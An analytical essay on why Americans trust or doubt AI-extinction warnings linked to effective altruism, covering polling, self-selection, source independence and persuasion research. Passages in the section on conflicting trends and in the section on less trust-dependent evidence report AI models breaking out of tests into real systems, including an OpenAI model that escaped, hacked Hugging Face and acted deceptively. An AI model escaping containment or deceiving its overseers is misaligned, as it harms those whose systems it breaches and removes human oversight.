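People can disbelieve a warning without knowing who made it. YouGov's poll in May and June asked about five statements without naming who had made them. Half of Americans disagreed with the one about everyone on Earth dying, which came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades. Few are likely to have recognised it as his. Another, adapted from Pope Leo XIV, was that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 83% agreed. Support for the pope's ideas was similar among people who liked him and people who did not. YouGov concluded that his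 ideas about AI divide people less than other aspects of his papacy.

### Why the polls cannot isolate the campaign

The change between two polls combines several effects:

observed change = effect of the warnings + effect of the campaign + effect of everything else

Suppose that Coxon's resignation and the company leaders' appeals raised Republicans' concern by 10 points and the administration's attacks lowered it by 10. A pollster would find no change and might conclude that neither had mattered. To separate the two effects, she would have needed to interview people in the six days between Coxon's announcement and Trump's call to Huang, and again later. Even that would not have separated them perfectly, because *All-In* had already begun its attack.

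Researchers often deal with this problem by comparing a group that an event affected with one it did not. Republicans' answers on the pace of AI fell by about 16 points and Democrats' rose by about 4, so with Democrats as the comparison group, the campaign's effect on Republicans would be about −20 points. This calculation assumes that the warnings moved both parties equally and that the campaign did not affect Democrats. But Democrats became less willing to take a Covid vaccine when they heard that Trump endorsed it, so some may have become more worried about AI when they heard him call the danger a hoax. In that case, the 20-point figure would partly measure Democrats' reaction to the campaign.

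Britain is a rough comparison because its public has no stake in American parties. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing concern there in September, after the same warnings. This suggests worry would also have grown in the United States without Trump's attacks, but it doesn't show by how much or among whom.

Several other things were changing at the same time. Lichtenberg points out that opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Campaigners were spending money on both sides. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported on an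 effort to increase Republicans' support for AI safeguards, which would have pushed opinion in the opposite direction from the operation Sacks supported.

Lichtenberg also suggests that Coxon's warning spread partly through what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. This can happen with true or false claims, and it could equally have helped spread the idea that effective altruists had staged the alarm.

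Despite these problems, the polls show that the campaign did not quickly persuade most Americans to stop worrying, since 73% were still concerned about human survival at the end of September. It did not end concern among Trump's supporters either, because about half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 47% of all respondents wanted them to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But the polls do not show whether the campaign had no effect on Republicans or kept many of them from becoming as alarmed as Democrats.

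They also leave out the people the memo was written to influence, Trump and the officials around him. A few dozen of them could decide what happens to a safety law without any change in public opinion. Basu reports that people inside the AI companies fear warnings of catastrophe will come to be seen as opposition to Trump. If that happens, Republican legislators may avoid repeating a warning that they and many of their voters believe.

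## Whether doubting EA-linked warnings is justified

Some distrust of effective altruists' warnings about AI would be reasonable even if no politician had ever attacked the movement. Critics argue that AI companies profit from fear, that people who already expect disaster choose to work on AI safety, that many of those giving warnings share funders and friends, and that the movement's leaders misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried. If any of these arguments is right, these people might well have given the same warnings even if AI were safe, so their warnings would be weaker evidence of danger (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio would be closer to 1).

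The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular with effective altruists, answered some of these critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He argues that stories about corporate schemes are "clearly false". He is socially close to the people he defends, so his word alone should not reassure a critic, but most of his evidence is public.

### Whether companies profit from fear

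Customers who hear that AI could kill everyone may conclude that it is powerful enough to run their businesses, and governments may decide to trust only a few large companies with it. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines drone makers proposing a "regulatory cartel" to save the public from superintelligent dogs that fly drones. The software engineer Ian Duncan similarly warns in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) that a handful of companies are using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology.

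Anthropic's lobbying gives this suspicion some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of an AI bill from the company. Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction very seriously, yet he doubted that the bill was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. But overriding state law would have freed Anthropic's rivals from state rules too, so the draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted convenient rules than that it wanted to shut out competitors.

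Alexander replies that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in technology, he debated the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and a 62-page record of the discussion survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He had these fears before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have invented them to sell its products.

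Sincere executives can still speak when it is most profitable, or draft laws that happen to suit them. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving warnings believe them, but says this is no reason for anyone else to believe them. Alexander's evidence is much stronger against the claim that these people are lying than against the claim that they are wrong.

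Some of the people who have spoken out also gave up money to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. The warnings have also worked badly as marketing, since most Americans in Quinnipiac's September survey wanted AI companies to slow down or pause.

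Money can bias people who play down the risks of AI as well as people who warn about them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

### Who chooses to work on AI safety

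If people join a field because they already believe it is dangerous, their later warnings are weak evidence of what they found there. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, makes this argument about Jacob Coxon. News reports presented Coxon as a programmer whose work had alarmed him, but Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, replies that Coxon "was an EA before he was a hands-on AI researcher".

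Goertzel reports that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, says he received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. He also points out that 80,000 Hours had long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

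If this account is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than a neutral engineer's would be. The account doesn't show that anyone staged the resignation, and Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. Coxon's background also matters less for some of his claims, such as his statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. He worked beside them, so he was well placed to know what they believed, whatever he had believed in 2021.

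*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, suggests how strong self-selection can be. Before the event, the typical audience member put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar at around 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Changes to the question and two years of rapid progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing about a danger are clearly not typical.

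Another criticism of the movement partly contradicts the claim that its members were convinced from the start. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses it of attracting people who want to fight global poverty and then leading them to AI doom. Anyone who joined to buy malaria nets and later came to fear AI must have changed their mind, perhaps because they found the arguments convincing or because they adopted their new friends' opinions, as Kahan's theory would predict.

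A more basic problem is that worried people may be drawn to AI safety, and studying it may also make people worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to AI safety's central ideas. Their relative calm could therefore come from better judgement or from unfamiliarity with those ideas. Self-selection can also make AI developers more optimistic as a group, since people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to make a career of building it.

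### What researchers outside the companies think

Surveys reduce self-selection because they also reach people who would never have announced their views. Katja Grace has led four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The most recent results, from 2024, are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander uses them to argue that experts with no ties to big companies are "just as concerned" as those with them. Most of the respondents were academics, he says, and over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

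Most AI researchers ignore surveys about AI risk. In 2023, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778, or about 15%, replied. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. If half of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more, but only 30% of the others would have, the share among everyone contacted would be about a third, and the median estimate would be below 5%.

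In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers the objection that the survey mainly attracted people already worried about AI. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who began answering reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and only 10.3% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest, so committed campaigners can't explain that figure.

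These checks make a large bias unlikely but do not rule it out. Even if every researcher who didn't reply in 2023 put the risk at zero, more than 1,300 published researchers still put it at 5% or higher. That refutes the claim that only companies and their friends are worried, but it doesn't establish what a typical researcher thinks.

The wording of the questions causes more trouble. Grace's team randomly assigned people one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for AI causing such an outcome by any route, and 10% for AI causing it because humans could not control it. The second outcome is only one form of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She also cites a study in which people gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as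 death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". She notes that other researchers have not repeated this result.

"Disempowerment" also covers more than extinction, and Grace thinks many respondents had other disasters in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. If respondents were guessing about an unspecified process, their answers add little to a warning, even if they are independent.

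Other surveys have had lower or different results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a median 2% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This doesn't contradict Grace's results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. On the separate question of policy, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

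Alexander is therefore right that serious concern extends well beyond the companies, but "just as concerned" is an overstatement, because several of the people he names are much more worried than the typical respondent. Hinton has put the chance of destruction between 10% and 50%, and Kokotajlo puts it at about 80%.

### How many separate voices there are

Duncan's earlier essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), traces many of the loudest warnings to the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with effective altruism. Duncan describes its members as a social scene connected by friendships, love affairs and grants, "not a secret society". They may agree with one another without anyone planning it.

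The financial and professional connections are easy to document. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving that funder, where he had led research on AI risk, for a company that builds AI. The evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears for profit also places him in this network. He was debating with Yudkowsky in 2013, and he spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2017.

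How much these shared origins matter depends on how far the sources relied on one another. Suppose a hearer thinks a danger is 10% likely and hears three warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sources are independent, she should multiply her odds by 3 three times:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or 75%

If two of them only repeat the first, she should multiply once:

1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or 25%

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that each source, when judging for itself, warns about 60% of real dangers and 20% of false ones, which gives the ratio of 3. The first source always judges for itself, but each of the other two just follows the first source half the time. Once the first source has warned, each of the others will warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% if it is not, a ratio of only 1.33.

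| How often the second and third sources follow the first | Belief after three warnings |
|---|---|
| Never | 75% |
| One time in five | 54% |
| Half the time | 37% |
| Always | 25% |

Even occasional copying therefore removes much of the value of extra voices. A shared mistake can be worse, because more voices cannot correct it. Suppose the hearer thinks there is a 30% chance that the community's common assumptions would lead all its members to warn even if AI were safe. Then, however many members warn, their combined warnings have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, which would raise her estimate from 10% to no more than 27%.

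Long lists of signatures are especially easy to overcount as independent judgments. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence that experts and public figures signed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of two competing companies, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, so they did not all answer to the same employer. But each agreed to a text someone else wrote, and few are likely to have investigated the question separately.

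Many members have stopped using the movement's name, which makes these connections harder to see. A post on one of its forums, *the soul of ea is in trouble*, likens the trend to a "tidal wave". A legislator who hears from three of these members may not realise that they learned the same arguments in the same place.

Warnings from within the network, including those of Coxon and his colleagues at Anthropic, probably belong near the bottom of the table. Hinton and Bengio add more, because they were established researchers long before the movement existed and changed their minds late in their careers. But they are not fully independent, since they are longtime colleagues who know the same arguments. Grace's respondents are mostly outsiders, but many had hardly considered the question, and her group has links to the AI safety community. Nobody has measured how much these people rely on one another.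 A hearer should count their warnings as more than one independent voice, but no more than several.

### FTX and the movement's judgement

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX raises doubts about the judgement of effective altruism's leaders. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once sympathised with the movement, now calls it a dangerous cult. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls that William MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and became his moral adviser. On this argument, people who could not see through a friend and donor should not expect the public to trust them about the future of humanity.

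Recognising a fraud and assessing a technology are different skills, however. Professional investors with access to FTX's managers also misjudged Bankman-Fried, and few people would conclude that those investors know nothing about software. The episode is more relevant to how effective altruists judge their allies. Those who trust Anthropic to build dangerous technology carefully, partly because they know and like its founders, are making the kind of judgement that failed with FTX.

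Goertzel argues that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX used the interests of future people to excuse crimes against living ones. He thinks it unfair to blame the whole movement but doesn't consider its connection to the crimes a coincidence. Someone who believes that extinction outweighs every other harm might also think it acceptable to exaggerate the danger. This possible motive gives listeners a reason to check specific claims, but it isn't evidence that anyone has exaggerated.

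A fair assessment of the movement's judgement would also include its predictions about AI. Joe Carlsmith recalls that when he joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, one summary of the ideas it was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He now thinks this focus was prescient, though he is judging his own side. The first three predictions have held up well, with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the success of the first three predictions is only modest evidence that it will.

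### Distrust from other directions

Many critics of the movement share none of the Trump administration's politics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that people who hold these views build harmful systems in pursuit of utopia, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the workers and minorities whom AI already harms. Greenwood makes a similar point in the drone story, where safety researchers worry about the dogs while ordinary drones keep falling on people.

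This is mainly an argument about priorities. If it is right, governments should spend more on present harms, but a future catastrophe would be no less likely. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) criticizes the policies instead, arguing that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Someone could accept both criticisms and still believe the warning.

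Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 added to the concern Williams had raised that the movement is too close to the AI companies to stop them. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, points out that the sale made many employees with ties to effective altruism extremely rich. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is now losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

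Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a friendlier version of Williams's complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Buterin has admired Alexander since he was a teenager. Alexander opposes the idea that worried employees should immediately leave AI companies and alert the public. He wants to keep open the possibility that careful companies could build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin replies that people who openly want to dominate the technology have effectively the same plan, since both call for the "good guys" to speed up.

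Sacks thinks people connected with Anthropic exaggerate the danger, while Williams thinks they do too little about it. Financial incentives partly support Williams's view, because employees who own shares in Anthropic gain if it grows quickly and so have a reason to play down dangers that could lead the government to halt its work. When they warn anyway, the warning deserves more weight than if they had nothing to lose, unless the rules they propose would protect Anthropic's lead. Anyone who suspects a conflict of interest therefore has to work out which statements it would encourage.

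### Doubting a person and doubting an argument

All these doubts are about people, and they matter only when a listener has to rely on someone's word. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because of its source. For example, a sum can be correct even if a dishonest person did it.

Checking a speaker's background is not a fallacy when the speaker is asking for trust. Duncan argues this in *Who Owns the Machines?*, under the heading "A reference check is not an ad hominem". An employer phones an applicant's former manager because the employer cannot yet see the applicant's work. Similarly, most people can judge Coxon's prediction of what AI could do by the end of the decade only by how much they trust him, so his funding and friendships are relevant.

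A warning's ties to effective altruism are not relevant to the reasoning behind it. Effective altruists often cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal hard enough would try to gain resources and remove obstacles. A critic can look for a flaw in this argument without knowing who paid Bostrom. She might argue that people can build useful systems that do not pursue goals in this way. Bostrom's admirers include a fraudster, but that is not a flaw in the argument.

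Experiments can also reduce the need for trust. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song cites two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Other researchers can run tests like these on any public model. If researchers who dislike effective altruism get the same results, the movement's finances are no longer a reason to doubt them.

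Checking has limits, though. Outsiders can't repeat a company's tests on models it has not released, and the company decides which results to publish, so conflicts of interest still matter even when its reports look like ordinary science. A successful hacking test also shows only that AI can hack. To infer a risk of human extinction from that, a person has to judge how much more capable AI will become, whether its makers can control it and how well societies would respond. Most people have to rely on someone else's judgement on those questions, and doubts about that person's interests, friends and record are reasonable grounds for giving the judgement less weight.

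## Which messengers and methods make a warning more credible

When people dismiss a warning about AI because of its links to effective altruism, someone who believes the warning can look for a messenger from the audience's own group, bring together people from opposing camps, offer evidence that doesn't depend on her word, or change how open she is about her ties to the movement. Researchers have tested the first approach most thoroughly, but on vaccines and climate change, not AI.

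### Messengers from the hearer's own group

Covid vaccination was a good test because unvaccinated Republicans had little faith in the usual authorities. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from late summer 2021 in which 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Donald Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for the scientific community's. Trump had recommended the vaccine on television that March but did little to publicise his support afterwards.

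In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of vaccination from leading Republicans, an endorsement from leading Democrats, or neutral material. Intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the neutral material, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic one. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues found a larger effect among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (2021). Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. That estimate is rough because each group had only about 130 people.

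Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and a loyal Republican might say yes only because Trump had asked. Larsen and colleagues measured actual vaccinations instead. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 on a 27-second YouTube advertisement that combined clips of Trump recommending vaccination in Fox News interviews. They chose 1,014 counties at random from those where fewer than half of people were vaccinated, and showed the advertisement there 11.6 million times to about 6 million viewers. Then they compared vaccinations in these counties with vaccinations in similar counties that did not get the advertisement.

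The average county gained an estimated 103 first doses, which makes about 104,000 in total. Each cost roughly a dollar, far less than the $24 per extra vaccination in a Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck, since the true effect in the average county could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 50 doses to a gain of about 260. Larsen and colleagues report a probability of 0.097 that chance alone would produce so large an increase. They considered only increases, and a test that also allowed for the advertisement putting people off would give about 0.19.

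The advertisement also seems to have worked least where Trump was most popular. Counties that had given him less than 69.4% of their vote gained about 259 more doses than counties that had given him more. Since the average gain was 103, this implies that the less pro-Trump counties gained around 230 doses and the others gained none. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in the most conservative places faced the strongest social pressure against the vaccine, and note that crowds of Trump's supporters booed him for recommending it. This fits Kahan's view that neighbours and workmates do more than politicians to keep people in line with their group's position.

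Other experiments from the same period had less success. In spring 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues surveyed 7,249 unvaccinated Americans, telling some that a particular public figure had endorsed the vaccine and mentioning no endorser to others. None of the endorsements, including Trump's, clearly helped on average, and Joe Biden's lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 9.7 percentage points. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial from April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. The results may differ partly because Baxter-King's participants saw only a name in a survey question, while Robertson's watched Trump make his case. Baxter-King's sample also included Democrats and independents.

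Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk, because the question is whether to believe in a danger. In The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe giving 1,338 people an article in which a Republican politician disputed the science of climate change. Some read only the article, and others also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The Republican correction worked best among Republicans and independents, raising their rating of how serious climate change is by up to 15% more than the scientists' correction did.

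Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, so on average fewer than 70 of them saw each version of the article. In a smaller pilot study, Republicans rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that human activity affects the climate. The average was 5.4 after the denial alone, 5.6 after a correction from scientists and 6.2 after one from Republicans. The pilot was too small to show that Republican sources were more persuasive than scientists, and its corrections differed in wording as well as source.

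Democrats also agreed more with climate science when a Republican corrected the article than when a Democrat did, so shared identity may not be the main reason the Republican correction worked. Benegal and Scruggs's explanation, reported in UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, is that a Republican who speaks against the party's position seems more believable because doing so is risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman, lost his seat in a 2010 primary after calling for climate action.

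Bayes' theorem supports this explanation. Suppose a politician who fears for his seat would warn about 30% of real dangers and 1% of false ones. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 30, so it should raise a hearer's estimate of the danger from 10% to 77%. The careful source in the earlier example, with a ratio of 8, would raise it to 47%. The politician stays silent about most real dangers, but his rare warnings are strong evidence. A conservative who has always disliked technology companies gives up less by warning about AI, so his warning is weaker evidence even if his audience likes him more.

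Sharing the audience's party does not always help a messenger. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) found that corrections backed by people's own party reduced false beliefs no more than ordinary corrections did. In the vaccine studies, the party's leader endorsed the vaccine, but a Republican who warns about AI now contradicts a leader who has called the danger a hoax. Such a warning is riskier for the messenger, which should make it more credible, but fewer Republicans will be willing to give it.

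### Coalitions that cross political lines

A coalition gives each listener at least one messenger from their own side and makes the warning harder to treat as a rival group's cause. If the members reached their views separately, their agreement is also better evidence than agreement among the same number of people from a single movement.

The best-known example for AI is the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan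 friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

A second coalition followed in March 2026, when Hardin (2026) announced shared principles for the institute in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. The newspaper Dawn names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Congress of Christian Leaders among them. The declaration objects to companies replacing people as workers, carers and companions, so someone could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. To get more camps to join, organisers usually have to settle for a text that commits each camp to less.

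No published study seems to have measured whether either coalition made anyone more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that more than eight in ten likely voters wanted human oversight of AI. But the poll was conducted about two weeks before the declaration came out, so it cannot show how the signatories' names affected public opinion.

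Evidence about religious leaders and Republican politicians has the same gap. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. They showed people quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Of the voters surveyed, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works "against the working man". Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The survey shows that the pope's and Hawley's messages appeal to people, but not whether naming the speakers would add to that appeal. Neither quotation was about extinction.

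Baxter-King and colleagues' October 2020 survey is the nearest test of a mixed coalition. Trump's endorsement of a Covid vaccine lowered average willingness to take it and divided the parties. Both effects disappeared when the question named Anthony Fauci as an endorser alongside Trump. Adding an endorser from the other side may therefore cancel the harm a divisive one does, without making the message more persuasive than it would be with no endorser. Across the whole project, Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that endorsements tended to be divisive, useless or harmful, and that trusted authorities do better when they are not politicians.

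Some Republican politicians are nonetheless backing AI rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn has released a large legislative proposal she named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2*. These bills give Republican voters a cue from their own party about AI policy, but not necessarily a warning that AI could end humanity. A voter can support a kill switch solely out of concern about hacking.

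In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, garrison (2026) argues that campaigners worry too much about partisan allies, because a politician who takes up a popular cause gains from it without harming it. The example is right-wing commentators who praised the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders for opposing surveillance cameras while making clear that they still disliked him. Trump's vaccine endorsement is evidence against this as a general rule, because his name put Democrats off even though about two-thirds of Americans already wanted the vaccine. The commentators also had their own reasons to dislike the cameras, whereas someone who has no opinion about AI may respond more to the messenger.

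### Evidence that needs less trust

People who can confirm that an event happened have less need to judge whether the person reporting it is honest. Engagious saw signs of this in its dial tests, where conservatives found a script about a real incident more persuasive than one that cited the heads of AI companies. The firm ran the tests in two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women met in separate groups. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or name a sponsor, so readers cannot judge how much the results depend on a few people or whether a sponsor wanted a particular answer.

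The incident Engagious added to the script in August was the escape of an OpenAI model that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious had expected talking first about familiar problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to earn enough credibility to introduce the larger danger, but had not foreseen that people would also need a real incident. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The admission may have helped too, because a listener has less reason to think a speaker naive when the speaker raises the listener's main objection.

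In the July groups, participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In August, conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly and preferred specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself even if America did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners who only want to pass one of these policies may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

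Focus groups are good for finding out how people understand a message and which arguments puzzle or annoy them. They cannot show how many conservatives would react the same way, because the groups are small and participants hear one another's opinions. They can also suggest the wrong remedy. Robertson and colleagues tested Trump's video against one in which a public health expert gave five facts about the vaccine, because focus groups had suggested that such facts would work best with Republicans. Only Trump's video made a clear difference. The change between July and August suggests an idea worth testing in a randomised experiment, in which only half the participants would hear about the incident.

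Larger experiments suggest that information can persuade both sides. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues told half of 30,857 people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks indoors only for the unvaccinated. This raised support for that policy by 6 percentage points, with no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. After the agency began recommending masks for everyone, telling people so raised support by only 1.5 points, again by similar amounts in both parties. The agency's standing with Democrats has since fallen, so citing it might be less effective now.

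Campaigners who rely on incidents have to wait for something to go wrong, and a warning that depends on one event becomes less credible if later reports show that somebody exaggerated it. A careful messenger would also admit how far the Hugging Face incident is from extinction, even though the horrified participants might have accepted the larger conclusion without the missing steps in the argument.

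### Distance from effective altruism, or disclosure

Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism, but the White House memo named them anyway. Curi and Caputo report that the memo also mentions Daniela Amodei's husband, who once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety, and calls such links "The Anthropic knot". Her statement that she does not identify with the movement's terminology may be accurate, but a reader who learns about her husband only after reading it may feel that she left out the important part.

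Open Philanthropy publicly changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, explaining that it was working with more donors besides its original funders. Even so, a congressional aide who remembers the 2023 reports about Open Philanthropy's fellowships may not recognise the same funder under its new name. The change did not protect it from hostile writers. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an attack on AI safety campaigners in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, uses the new name and identifies Dustin Moskovitz as its funder.

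The newsletter targets Humans First, the group behind the letter in which Trump loyalists asked him to vet powerful AI models. The Dossier accuses two employees of the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, of founding the group without advertising their jobs at the center. It treats conservative co-founders and signatories as a disguise. Yet it concedes that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may well be genuine and rooted in their own beliefs. That concession is easy to miss in an article about deceit, so an undisclosed tie can harm even messengers who had nothing to hide.

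Disclosure can also make a message less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot experiment, the persuasive effect was about a quarter smaller among people who read that their source favoured the other party. The loss might be smaller when speakers volunteer such a tie themselves, since candour is a sign of honesty, but nobody seems to have tested this with warnings about AI.

Suppose that disclosing a tie costs a warning some amount of its effect, and that having someone else expose it later costs k times as much. Hiding the tie costs nothing if nobody finds out, so

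expected cost of hiding = chance of exposure × k × cost of disclosing

If a messenger loses k times as much trust when a hidden tie is exposed as when it is disclosed, hiding the tie loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 1/k. Trump supporters who were surprised by *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who had expected it. If surprise multiplies the loss of trust from a hidden tie by the same amount, the chance of exposure would have to be below a threshold somewhere between a third and a half for hiding to be better. This estimate is rough because those supporters had learned of an open endorsement, not a secret.

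Hidden ties behind AI warnings are likely to be exposed, because reporters, political opponents and rival campaigners are all looking for them. In the *Stanford Review* article *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) presents a network of political committees, charities and research groups as evidence that effective altruists planned the campaign for an AI slowdown. Opponents can also use one messenger's hidden tie against all the others. If ten messengers each hide a tie with a 10% chance of exposure, and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be exposed.

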